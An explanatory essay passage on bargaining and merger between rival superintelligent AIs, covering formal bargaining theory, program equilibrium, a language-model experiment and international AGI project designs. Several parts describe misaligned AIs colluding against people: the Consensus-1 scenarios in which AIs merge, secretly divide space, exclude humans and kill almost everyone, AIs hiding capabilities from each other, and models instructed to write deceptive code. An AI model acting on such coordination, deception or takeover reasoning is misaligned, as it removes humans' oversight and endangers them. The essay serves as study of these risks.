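Nash derived his rule from four conditions. The settlement should waste nothing, treat the parties alike if their positions are alike, and not depend on the units in which they measure utility. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should also not change the settlement. Some theorists reject this last condition. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces it and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Here the answer is again 18 and 2, because neither side could have gained more than 2.

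Strength matters because it changes the disagreement point. Suppose A builds weapons that would raise B's losses in a war from 1 to 3 without changing A's chance of winning. War is now worth −1 to B, and the Nash solution moves to 19 for A and 1 for B. A gains 1 by making war worse for B, even though no war takes place. An AI that expects to merge may therefore have a reason to arm itself first. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to distinguish this kind of hard bargaining from extortion.

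Other writers use a looser rule. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted in *values handshakes*, imagines two superintelligences merging into one that weights their values in proportion to their strength or their chance of military victory. In the original example, A's 90% chance of winning would entitle it to 90% of 20, which is 18, as in Nash's solution. After A builds its more destructive weapons, the two rules give different results, because A's chance of winning is still 90%. Neither rule gives the parties an equal say. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* accepts that power determines the terms of such compromises, but presents this as regrettable.

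### When a weighted sum gives one side everything

The obvious next step would be to turn a split of 18 and 2 into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If A and B value their shares linearly, so that every extra factory is worth as much as the one before, this goes badly wrong. The merged AI would maximise

0.9x + 0.1(20 − x) = 2 + 0.8x

which keeps rising as x rises. It would give A all 20 and B nothing. B could have expected 1 from a war, so it would refuse to merge. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same result. With equal weights, the total is 10 however the AI divides the factories, and it has no reason to choose 18 and 2 over any other split.

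Working backwards from the bargain doesn't help either. Any settlement that wastes nothing maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' utilities. In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor describes how to recover the weights from the rate at which one party's loss becomes the other's gain. Here, B gains exactly as much as A gives up, so every possible split implies equal weights.

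A and B therefore need another rule. They could write the split of 18 and 2 into the new AI as a tie-breaker, or have it draw lots for the whole stake, with A holding nine tickets out of ten. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that extra gains count for a little less.

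Suppose each AI's score is its share minus a thousandth of the square of that share. Equal weights give each AI 10, while weights of about 0.508 and 0.492 give them 18 and 2. A change of less than 0.01 in the weights moves 8 of the 20 from one AI to the other. When utilities are nearly linear, the weights are therefore a poor guide to how much each AI will receive, and a tiny error in setting them could greatly reduce one AI's share.

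This difficulty shrinks if extra resources quickly become less valuable to an AI as its share grows. For example, if each AI's utility were the logarithm of its share, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would produce shares of exactly 18 and 2 with no additional rule.

### Paperclips and staples

On 7 September 2008, Dai posted two counterexamples to his own proposal in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In one of them, an AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item and 0 otherwise, so at most one can succeed. Both would fail if they peacefully divided the universe into equal halves, and a ruinous war might also leave neither with 60%.

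Suppose a merged AI would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 94% chance of reaching the staple target. If it maximises the sum of the two utility functions, it will always make paperclips, because they have the higher expected utility. The staple AI can work this out beforehand and will not agree to merge.

A and B would both accept a coin toss, because each would get close to an even chance of success. But the merged AI scores the toss at 0.945, halfway between its scores for the two certain choices, so it still prefers paperclips. Under expected utility, a lottery's score is the average of the scores of its possible results, so it can never be higher than the best of them. A and B could adjust the weights until paperclips and staples tied exactly. The merged AI would then be indifferent between tossing the coin and picking one, and the slightest evidence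 about which target was easier would break the tie.

Economists had met this problem long before. Mongin and Pivato trace it to Peter Diamond, who objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's formula values giving a benefit to one person outright the same as tossing a coin to decide who gets it, even though the toss seems fairer. Mark Machina later described a mother who has a present for one of her two children and would rather draw lots than choose. Harsanyi replied that a social observer should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and Sen answered that the example cast doubt on those very standards. The two AIs may not care about fairness, but they need the lottery because one of them will not join without it.

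They could solve the problem by building the toss into the machine. When first switched on, it would generate a random number that determined whether it made paperclips or staples from then on. Critch's mathematics allows a one-time choice of this kind. After the toss, the machine is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but no such maximiser would strictly prefer to make the toss. Dai concluded more generally that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one yet agree to merge into one that standard decision theory counts as irrational.

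### The safe

Dai's other counterexample is about beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. The next day they may try combinations at a cost of $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors, the beliefs a reasoner holds before seeing the evidence. If they stay separate, both will try their guesses, because each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2.

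Dai had suggested in July that a merged AI should average the two sets of beliefs as well as the two utility functions. An AI built this way would give each guess a probability of about 0.45. It would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either one, so it would keep its money and leave the safe shut. The original AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

An outsider might side with the merged AI, because at most one combination is right and so at least one of the AIs is badly overconfident. Mongin and Pivato call it "spurious unanimity" when people support the same plan for incompatible reasons, and they doubt that an observer should defer to it. But A and B have to decide whether to merge using their own beliefs, and each thinks the other is mistaken.

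Mongin proved in 1995 that the clash is general. Suppose that A and B have different utility functions, that each maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, and that they agree about at least one choice. If the merged AI also maximises expected utility and respects unanimity, then A and B must have had identical beliefs before the merger. This is because the merged AI multiplies one probability by one utility for each way the world might turn out, but a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities contains two such products, one with A's probability and utility and one with B's. The two reduce to one for every possible plan only if A and B have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

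Some disagreements would disappear in a merger because the AIs would pool their evidence. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, A and B both start by assigning probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% to three possibilities. A then learns that the third is false, and B learns that the first is false. Each now gives the middle possibility only 4%, so averaging their beliefs also gives 4%. Yet their combined evidence proves that the middle possibility is true. A merged AI with both sets of records would see this immediately. The safe is a harder case because the two AIs have different priors, and neither has evidence that the other lacks.

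*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines an alternative to averaging beliefs called logarithmic pooling, which multiplies probabilities and rescales them. If the agents' welfare depends on their own beliefs in a particular way, they can all gain from it when there are three or more outcomes, but not when there are only two. Multiplying would not help with the safe, however. If each AI gives the other's guess a 5% chance, the pooled probability of each guess is still only about 45%.

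### Shifting influence towards the better predictor

In 2017, Critch instead proposed building a machine that keeps the parties' beliefs separate. He had in mind two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI or race to build their own. If they can't agree on what a shared system should do, they may prefer to race, so he wanted to make the terms of sharing more attractive.

In his main example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. The same example appears in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An equal division is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red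 and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

No robot with fixed weights can reliably carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below one-third, Bob gets it all. The robot cuts the cake in half if her weight is anywhere in between. To carry out the bet, the robot has to change the weights when it sees the cake.

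Critch worked out exactly how they should change. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. Any such policy, judged before the robot has seen anything, maximises a weighted sum of what Alice expects by her own beliefs and what Bob expects by his. Each person's expected utility is itself a sum over everything the robot might observe, with each possibility multiplied by the probability that the person gave it. So once the robot has made an observation o, it should maximise

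w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A | o] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B | o].

Here P_A(o) is the probability Alice gave to the observation, and E_A[U_A | o] is the utility she would expect after seeing it. Bob's terms are defined the same way. Each person's influence is therefore their original weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the robot saw. If both weights start at 0.5, a red cake leaves Alice with 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob with 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine-tenths of the total, which is more than two-thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

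When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their relative influence never changes, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. When they keep disagreeing, the shifts in influence compound. If the robot divided three cakes, with the same forecasts for each, and all three were red, Alice's wishes would then count 729 times as much as Bob's. Bob would have agreed to this at the start because he expected green cakes.

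The formula also removes the obstacle to merging in the case of the safe. The merged machine would judge A's guess by A's beliefs and B's guess by B's, value each attempt at 2.7, and try both combinations. If A's combination opened the lock, the machine would give A's goals more weight in what it did next.

Critch noticed that this machine behaves like a standard rational agent that is unsure which of two packages is correct, A's beliefs and values or B's. It treats the colour of a cake as evidence about whose wishes it should serve. This partly answers Dai's concern about irrationality, but only by linking facts to values in a way that neither party believes in.

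The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account, but in a real negotiation a party might lie about its beliefs, or exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, to get better terms. The formula also doesn't determine the starting weights, so a machine that ignored B completely would satisfy it with w_B set to 0. Critch and Russell add that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after the machine has settled their bets. Nations that kept their own armies and laboratories could withdraw once they began to lose influence, but AIs that had handed over all their assets could not.

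Dai later replied that the general argument for merging may not depend on these details. Theorists look for decision procedures that an AI would have no reason to abandon if it could rewrite itself, and he expected AIs to adopt procedures that also survive a merger. He suspected that updateless decision theory, which he had proposed, might already be one. An updateless agent picks the best complete plan at the outset and then follows it whatever it observes. In the cake example, it would give Alice a red cake because that was the original plan, without needing to change any weights. Dai admitted that he hadn't spent much time on the question, and noted that Critch's result leaves out logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the answers to calculations the AIs haven't yet done.

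## Whether rivals would merge, and who would be left out

Wei Dai returned to mergers in a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He argued that AIs would probably coordinate far more easily than people do, and on a larger scale, because they could combine their utility functions. Readers raised objections, and Dai answered several.

### Trusting the merged system

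Rivals might not trust each other, because either could fake the source code it shows. A participant in a related forum debate once concluded from this that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, but later called that conclusion too strong.

Another participant replied with a version of Dai's merger that needs no such proof. The two AIs would agree on a design, build the new AI at a site both could watch, transfer their resources to it gradually and then shut down.

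Gradual transfer makes cheating less attractive. Suppose A and B each start with 100 units of military strength, and that strength adds up. Once each has handed over 30 units, the new AI has 60. If A then breaks the deal, its remaining 70 units face 130, made up of B's 70 and the new AI's 60. Once each has handed over 90, A would have 10 units against 190. A's odds are best before the transfer begins, and A chose not to attack then.

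The danger is that a party might hold something back. Hiding ten units of ordinary weapons would not help A much, but hiding a rapidly improving copy of itself, or a weapon that is deadly in small amounts, could give it a large advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose 2025 scenario AI 2027 includes a merger, expect the new system to search for what was hidden. Once it runs most of a country's computers, it can hunt for secret data centres there.

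Joint construction also helps the last two groups, which would have no trusted third party to confirm that both had rewritten themselves. Each can inspect the new AI as it is built. But if they could not hand over their assets to the new AI, for example because human owners forbade it, they would still lack a third party to check that both had complied.

Another objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) argues that this seems increasingly likely, and compares reading another AI's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai had already suggested that an AI might not need to write its goals as a formula. It could isolate the parts of its neural network that encode them, and the merged AI could maximise a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. He conceded that the AIs would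 probably still have to look inside the networks to set the weights.

If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of it to separate, Dai expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete it, because they could merge. This assumes that the AIs with separable goals would be nearly as capable, and that the competition would last long enough for merging to make a difference. If there are only a few superintelligences, all trained by similar methods, none may have separable goals.

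Even with clear goals, A and B would have to solve the alignment problem to make a very powerful new system pursue exactly what they had agreed. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is impossible today but will be easy once someone has learned to align superintelligences, since a method that can bind an AI to its developer's specification can also bind it to a treaty. The makers of two misaligned AIs would not have learned how to do this. The AIs might be better engineers than their makers, but they could not safely merge until they had solved the problem themselves.

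### Bargaining and coordination

One reader thought that human cooperation fails mainly over how to divide the gains, as when two children fight over a toy. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle. Large companies lose effort to shirking, office politics and red tape because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics chase publications because papers are easier to reward than work on the most important problems. AIs that could bind themselves to agreements would avoid such losses even if they bargained no better than people. If they could also inspect their own utility functions, they could use a formula such as Nash's bargaining solution to divide the gains.

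Rivals would still have reasons to lie about their strength. Suppose A claims to have a secret weapon and demands a larger share. One proposal is for B to promise the larger share if the claim passes an agreed check, and to build that promise into the new AI while A watches. But A would already have revealed information by mentioning the weapon. A weaker party might also drag out the talks while it armed itself.

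Optimists answer that nobody needs to build the weapons. If both AIs can predict how an arms race would end, they can settle as though it had already happened. That would save the resources the race would use, but the settlement would still favour whichever AI could do more damage.

Robin Hanson found the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination implausible on its face. He had written earlier that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked what the other obstacles were, since most coordination costs seemed to him to come from differences in values. Another reader suggested that the parties must also know that their values match, know that the others are willing to cooperate, and understand what they would gain.

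The kind of values that rival AIs share also matters. If two AIs both want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, their goals don't conflict. But if each wants only to make as many paperclips as possible itself, they will compete for steel, even though their goals can be described in the same words.

Dai also argues more generally, without relying on utility functions, that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating, and that competition will favour them. A critic pointed out that evolution often rewards free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing. Dai replied that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, which again requires a way for AIs to bind themselves.

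Several critics accepted that AIs would eventually coordinate better than people but expected the ability to grow gradually. Today's AIs cannot merge. If the critics are right, the first rival superintelligences may have to coexist for some time before they can merge safely, and until then the causes of war that Fearon described would still apply to them.

### Programs that read each other

AIs that could not merge might instead delegate particular decisions to programs that read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one submitted by each player, in which no player could do better by switching programs while the others kept theirs.

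The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once will both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program will face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

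One extra space in the code would break this arrangement. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues described a sturdier program, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code is quite different, and neither will cooperate with a defector as long as its logic is sound.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that both programs will cooperate, even though it seems circular for each to wait for proof about the other. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem's condition is therefore met, so a proof exists, and both programs cooperate if they search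 long enough to find it.

Small changes in design can reverse the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that prove things about each other's code. One such program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, although it sounds more generous than the program of Barasz and colleagues. If there were a proof that both would defect, each would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

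Program equilibrium addresses how a deal is enforced, but not how the gains are divided. In the chip-factory example, A and B could submit programs that fight unless A gets exactly 18.9 of the 20, or programs that fight unless A gets exactly 17.1. Either pair would be stable, because anyone who switched would cause a war. The players would still have to bargain over which pair to use, and choosing programs from different pairs could be disastrous.

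### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play games of this kind. They first checked whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They asked 12 models whether each of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

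The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pair of programs played a ten-round game and could read each other's code. After each game, the copies saw the opposing program and the results, and wrote new programs for the next one. Each run lasted ten games, and the researchers did ten runs. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

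All three kinds of copy generally scored best against cooperative copies. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative copies, but only moderately, and the copies told to deceive did not score much more than their opponents. Only the deceptive copies regularly wrote code designed to mislead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the kinds that scored above average became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative kind or the deceptive kind. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. In that game, the pure score-maximisers took over the population from every starting mixture.

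These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than the set-up suggests. The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models moved towards versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat works because the players meet again, but an AI that has lost a decisive war won't face its rival again. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle on cooperation.

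The experiment also guaranteed that the code each program read was genuine. The models that wrote the programs remained opaque, like two secretive governments exchanging a treaty that both can read. Exchanging programs could still be useful, because a superintelligence might find it easier to write a simple, checkable program than to explain itself. But the program would need real control over the assets in dispute, and an AI that misread one program in eight could lose everything to a rival.

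### Consensus-1

Two fictional scenarios describe how a merger might happen, including details that the abstract argument omits. They are not evidence that a merger would happen.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and have somewhat different goals. By 2029 both countries have built huge arsenals. The two AIs propose a treaty under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them. Its official goal is for both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. The AIs design Consensus-1 together, and the countries replace the old systems under international monitoring.

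The replacement happens in stages because a country that broke the deal with 30% of its systems replaced would have to fight that 30% as well as the whole of the other country. The compromise combines the goals of the two AIs but leaves out those of the people who signed the treaty. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone because they are in the way of its expansion.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written with help from Kokotajlo's group, reuses Consensus-1 in a different story, in which three AIs make the deal. Elara-3 largely shares the aims of the American government, while Agent-4 and the Chinese system Deep-2 are misaligned. The two misaligned AIs control enough weapons to do enormous damage, though they would probably lose a war. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of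 space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to manage for the United States and its allies.

The three then design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and the secret division of space. It is more like a government than a merged AI, because all three continue to exist and pursue their own goals within their shares. They therefore don't have to turn the split into weights in a combined utility function, an approach that failed badly with the chip factories.

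The transition is the hardest part. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes almost a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. They then fit servers with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors check for training, restore the connections and gradually restart the data centres. The author thinks the deal could collapse at any point during this period, and chose the version in which it holds partly because it was easier to model. Even the AIs are not certain that they have given Consensus-1 the right goals.

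Elara-3 is on the stronger side but settles for a quarter because it wants to avoid deaths and dislikes gambling. To see how much risk aversion can lower the share it accepts, suppose that a share of s% is worth √s to Elara-3, so that each extra per cent is worth less than the one before. A war with even odds of winning everything or nothing would be worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as a guaranteed 25% (√25 = 5). Elara-3 would therefore accept anything above a quarter, and it would accept less if it also counted the people who would die. An AI that cares about people may get worse terms for them than a more ruthless AI of the same strength would get for itself.

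### What people would lose

A successful merger would make war between the AIs less likely, but it would also end any protection people got from the AIs' rivalry. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on whether one power-seeking AI or several will emerge, suggests that several would probably be safer for humanity. Rival AIs might expose each other's plots or compete for human allies, whereas a merged AI would have no rival to expose it and would not need human allies. One of Dai's readers compared people who rely on such rivalry to nations facing colonisation by European powers that were constantly at war with each other yet divided up Africa more or less peacefully.

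Hanson had hoped that law would protect people. In a passage Dai quotes, he compares a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether their neighbours will respect their property. If the laws that protected people also kept the peace among the robots, the robots would have a reason to preserve them. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace.

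His reply is strongest if a few AIs merge quickly and completely. If thousands of AIs with different owners took decades to combine, they would need contracts and courts in the meantime, and people might keep their property for longer. But nothing in Hanson's argument would require the final merged system to respect that property.

People's share in a merger would depend on what they could expect without one. If the AIs could already take everything, people would have nothing to bargain with and could get a share only through an AI that cared about them or answered to them. Most governments might have no such AI. In the 2026 scenario, only the highest levels of the American government know about the division of space. Other leaders think they are signing a much narrower treaty, and they are less able than the AIs to check what Consensus-1 will do. Some later lose power because of it. China's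 government gets no part of Deep-2's half.

Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Dai pointed out that this might also exclude an AI that represents people from a merger. A rival that nobody can shut down would be reluctant to merge with a corrigible AI, because the people in charge could later switch off or alter the joint system. The corrigible AI's owners could give up this control so that it could merge, but they would then have to trust it completely.

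### Whether people should agree first

People would be in a much stronger position if they settled the terms before such systems existed. No superintelligence could threaten them yet, and every government could take part, including those with no advanced AI of their own.

Uncertainty about who will win could also make an early agreement fairer. Suppose two governments each think they have an even chance of ending up with everything, and value their shares by the same square-root rule as Elara-3. The gamble is worth 5 to each, while a guaranteed half is worth √50, or about 7.1, so both would agree to split evenly. If one later has a 90% chance of winning, the gamble is worth 9 to it, and it will no longer accept half. Both would refuse half even at the start if each overconfidently put its own chances at 90%.

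Making the agreement last is the harder problem. Fearon expects a rising state to break a promise to share power later, and a misaligned superintelligence would have even less reason to honour a treaty that people had signed before it existed. An early agreement would therefore have to control what anyone could build, while governments were still strong enough to enforce it. It could not rely on a treaty-bound AI like Consensus-1, because nobody yet knows how to make one.

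Governments would have to use cruder methods, such as inspecting data centres and restricting chips. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* suggests that preparing these methods would be useful even if a treaty came late. In that story, the emergency controls work only because people developed them before the crisis.

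## Designs for a single international project

Governments that agreed to build only one superintelligence would need an organisation to build it. Writers have proposed several designs, ranging from a laboratory with a worldwide monopoly to a company in which almost anyone could buy shares. The designs differ most on whether others could still develop advanced AI and how much control the United States, home to most of the leading developers, would keep.

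### The only lawful developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop AI above an agreed level. Its member countries would forbid everyone else on their territory to train a model using more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. Companies could still build specialised systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

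Under other proposals, companies would build powerful systems and auditors would then test them. Hausenloy and colleagues think the tests would come too late, because a system might improve rapidly while it is still in training. They point out that governments can regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to make one.

A monopoly would also let MAGIC work slowly. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and look for new designs they could prove safe. They would build more capable models only once they had such proofs, and if the proofs failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Safe designs may be less powerful and less profitable than ordinary ones, so a competitor that ignored safety could overtake the project if the law allowed competition.

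The site would be among the most secure on Earth. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and former staff could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They worry about leaks of safety research as well as models. For example, if outsiders learned of a technique that got the same performance out of a smaller model, they might be able to use it to make the largest models far more capable.

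The United States and China could found MAGIC with a few other countries, and every other country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad membership in the ban but narrow access to the most advanced research, so a member would not necessarily see what happened inside MAGIC. A country might therefore give up its own AI programme in return for greater safety and a share of the results. The first results would probably be scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share once made. If MAGIC later built general-purpose AI that it judged safe, member states could use it and divide the profits.

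Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal has no voting rule or veto, and it doesn't settle who would decide whether a system was safe enough to release. Voting rules helped to divide the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan, so a treaty could hardly leave them out. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside whether governments would agree to the proposal. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then turn those bans into a treaty.

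### How Intelsat divided power

The research group Forethought has worked out the voting in much more detail, using the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, as its model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat came to build the first global network of communications satellites.

In the early 1960s the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which would be more convincing if other countries took part. It also expected that AT&T would otherwise build a system that served mainly rich countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

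Countries had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The count included long-distance domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the American mainland, and the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. This share would shrink as other countries joined, but the newcomers could hold at most 17% in total, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent.

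The United States could not decide everything by itself, though. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European support. For certain decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Those three countries could then supply enough votes, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

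Members paid for the system and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company the American government had created for the purpose, managed the network and hired other firms to build it.

The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, no country could have more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT lost its management role by 1979. They also let members set up regional systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for a little over ten years. It gradually lost business to national and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it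 in 2001.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founders, despite its chip factories, so that China would be more likely to join later. China would not be a founder either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it.

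The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that kept to the rules would share another 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to governments, companies and individuals, although only countries could vote. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would be represented on a board of governors and vote in proportion to its shares.

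Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to place on the values it follows, and when to put it into use.

The rule about founders may be more important than the rule about votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, and shares without voting rights were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 67.5%. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and only the need for five other founders to agree would restrain it. The draft treaty at the end of the plan mentions the two-thirds requirement but not the founders.

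Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the US government tried to seize the project. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. Each founder would hold part of the key, and decrypting the weights would take six of the nine parts. The newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. Each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

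Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model could not automate much of AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Countries outside the project that respected the limit could buy access to some of the project's AI, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. They would also get a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

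The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, eventually building superintelligence. The project would probably bring AGI sooner, whereas MAGIC would begin by freezing capabilities. Forethought accepts the faster start because a large lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, when even a few months' pause could be valuable. Like Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead, Forethought's argument depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for safety.

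The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips by joining. Its allies could also press it to join, for example by refusing to sell it the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought mentions that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war if Washington tried to build AGI alone. If such threats led the United States to join, the project would result from the kind of threat that many people hope a single project would remove.

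The plan also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, with a deadline of 2045 or five years after the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. This promise may work less well for AI. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect a stronger bargaining position later. A lead in AI might grow instead, and Fearon's theory gives little reason to expect a country to hand back power just as it becomes dominant. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade this time.

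### Forethought's comparison with the alternatives

Forethought compares an international AGI project led by democracies with three alternatives, including a project run by the American government alone. Compared with that project, sharing control with allies would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely and give the project more legitimacy. Pooling resources with allies might also extend the project's lead over competitors. But a coalition would be more bureaucratic, which might cause it to fall behind or to mishandle a dangerous system. Secrets would also be harder to keep with more countries involved.

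An international project would be more likely than private companies under government regulation to achieve a monopoly, which would reduce the pressure to race. Governments might also protect the technology better than companies would. But centralisation could slow innovation and make it easier for someone to abuse the AI's power.

A UN-led project would have more legitimacy than Forethought's coalition and a better chance of including China, but Forethought thinks it is less feasible. It would involve more concessions to authoritarian governments, and a dispute in the Security Council could paralyse it.

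Forethought tentatively prefers the coalition, but the plan's author calls the plan a work in progress and is sure that many details are wrong. The author worries most that it would be very unusual, might make poor decisions, and could concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. The plan also gives most of the world's people very little say, which the author calls unjust but perhaps unavoidable if the United States is to join.

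Some of these doubts have grown since the author first wrote the plan. The author now thinks it more likely that AI research done by AI will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment because customers want AI that does what they intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, because gradual progress reduces the need for a single project that is free to stop, and competition does less harm if the market rewards safe AI.

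### Designs that leave room for several developers

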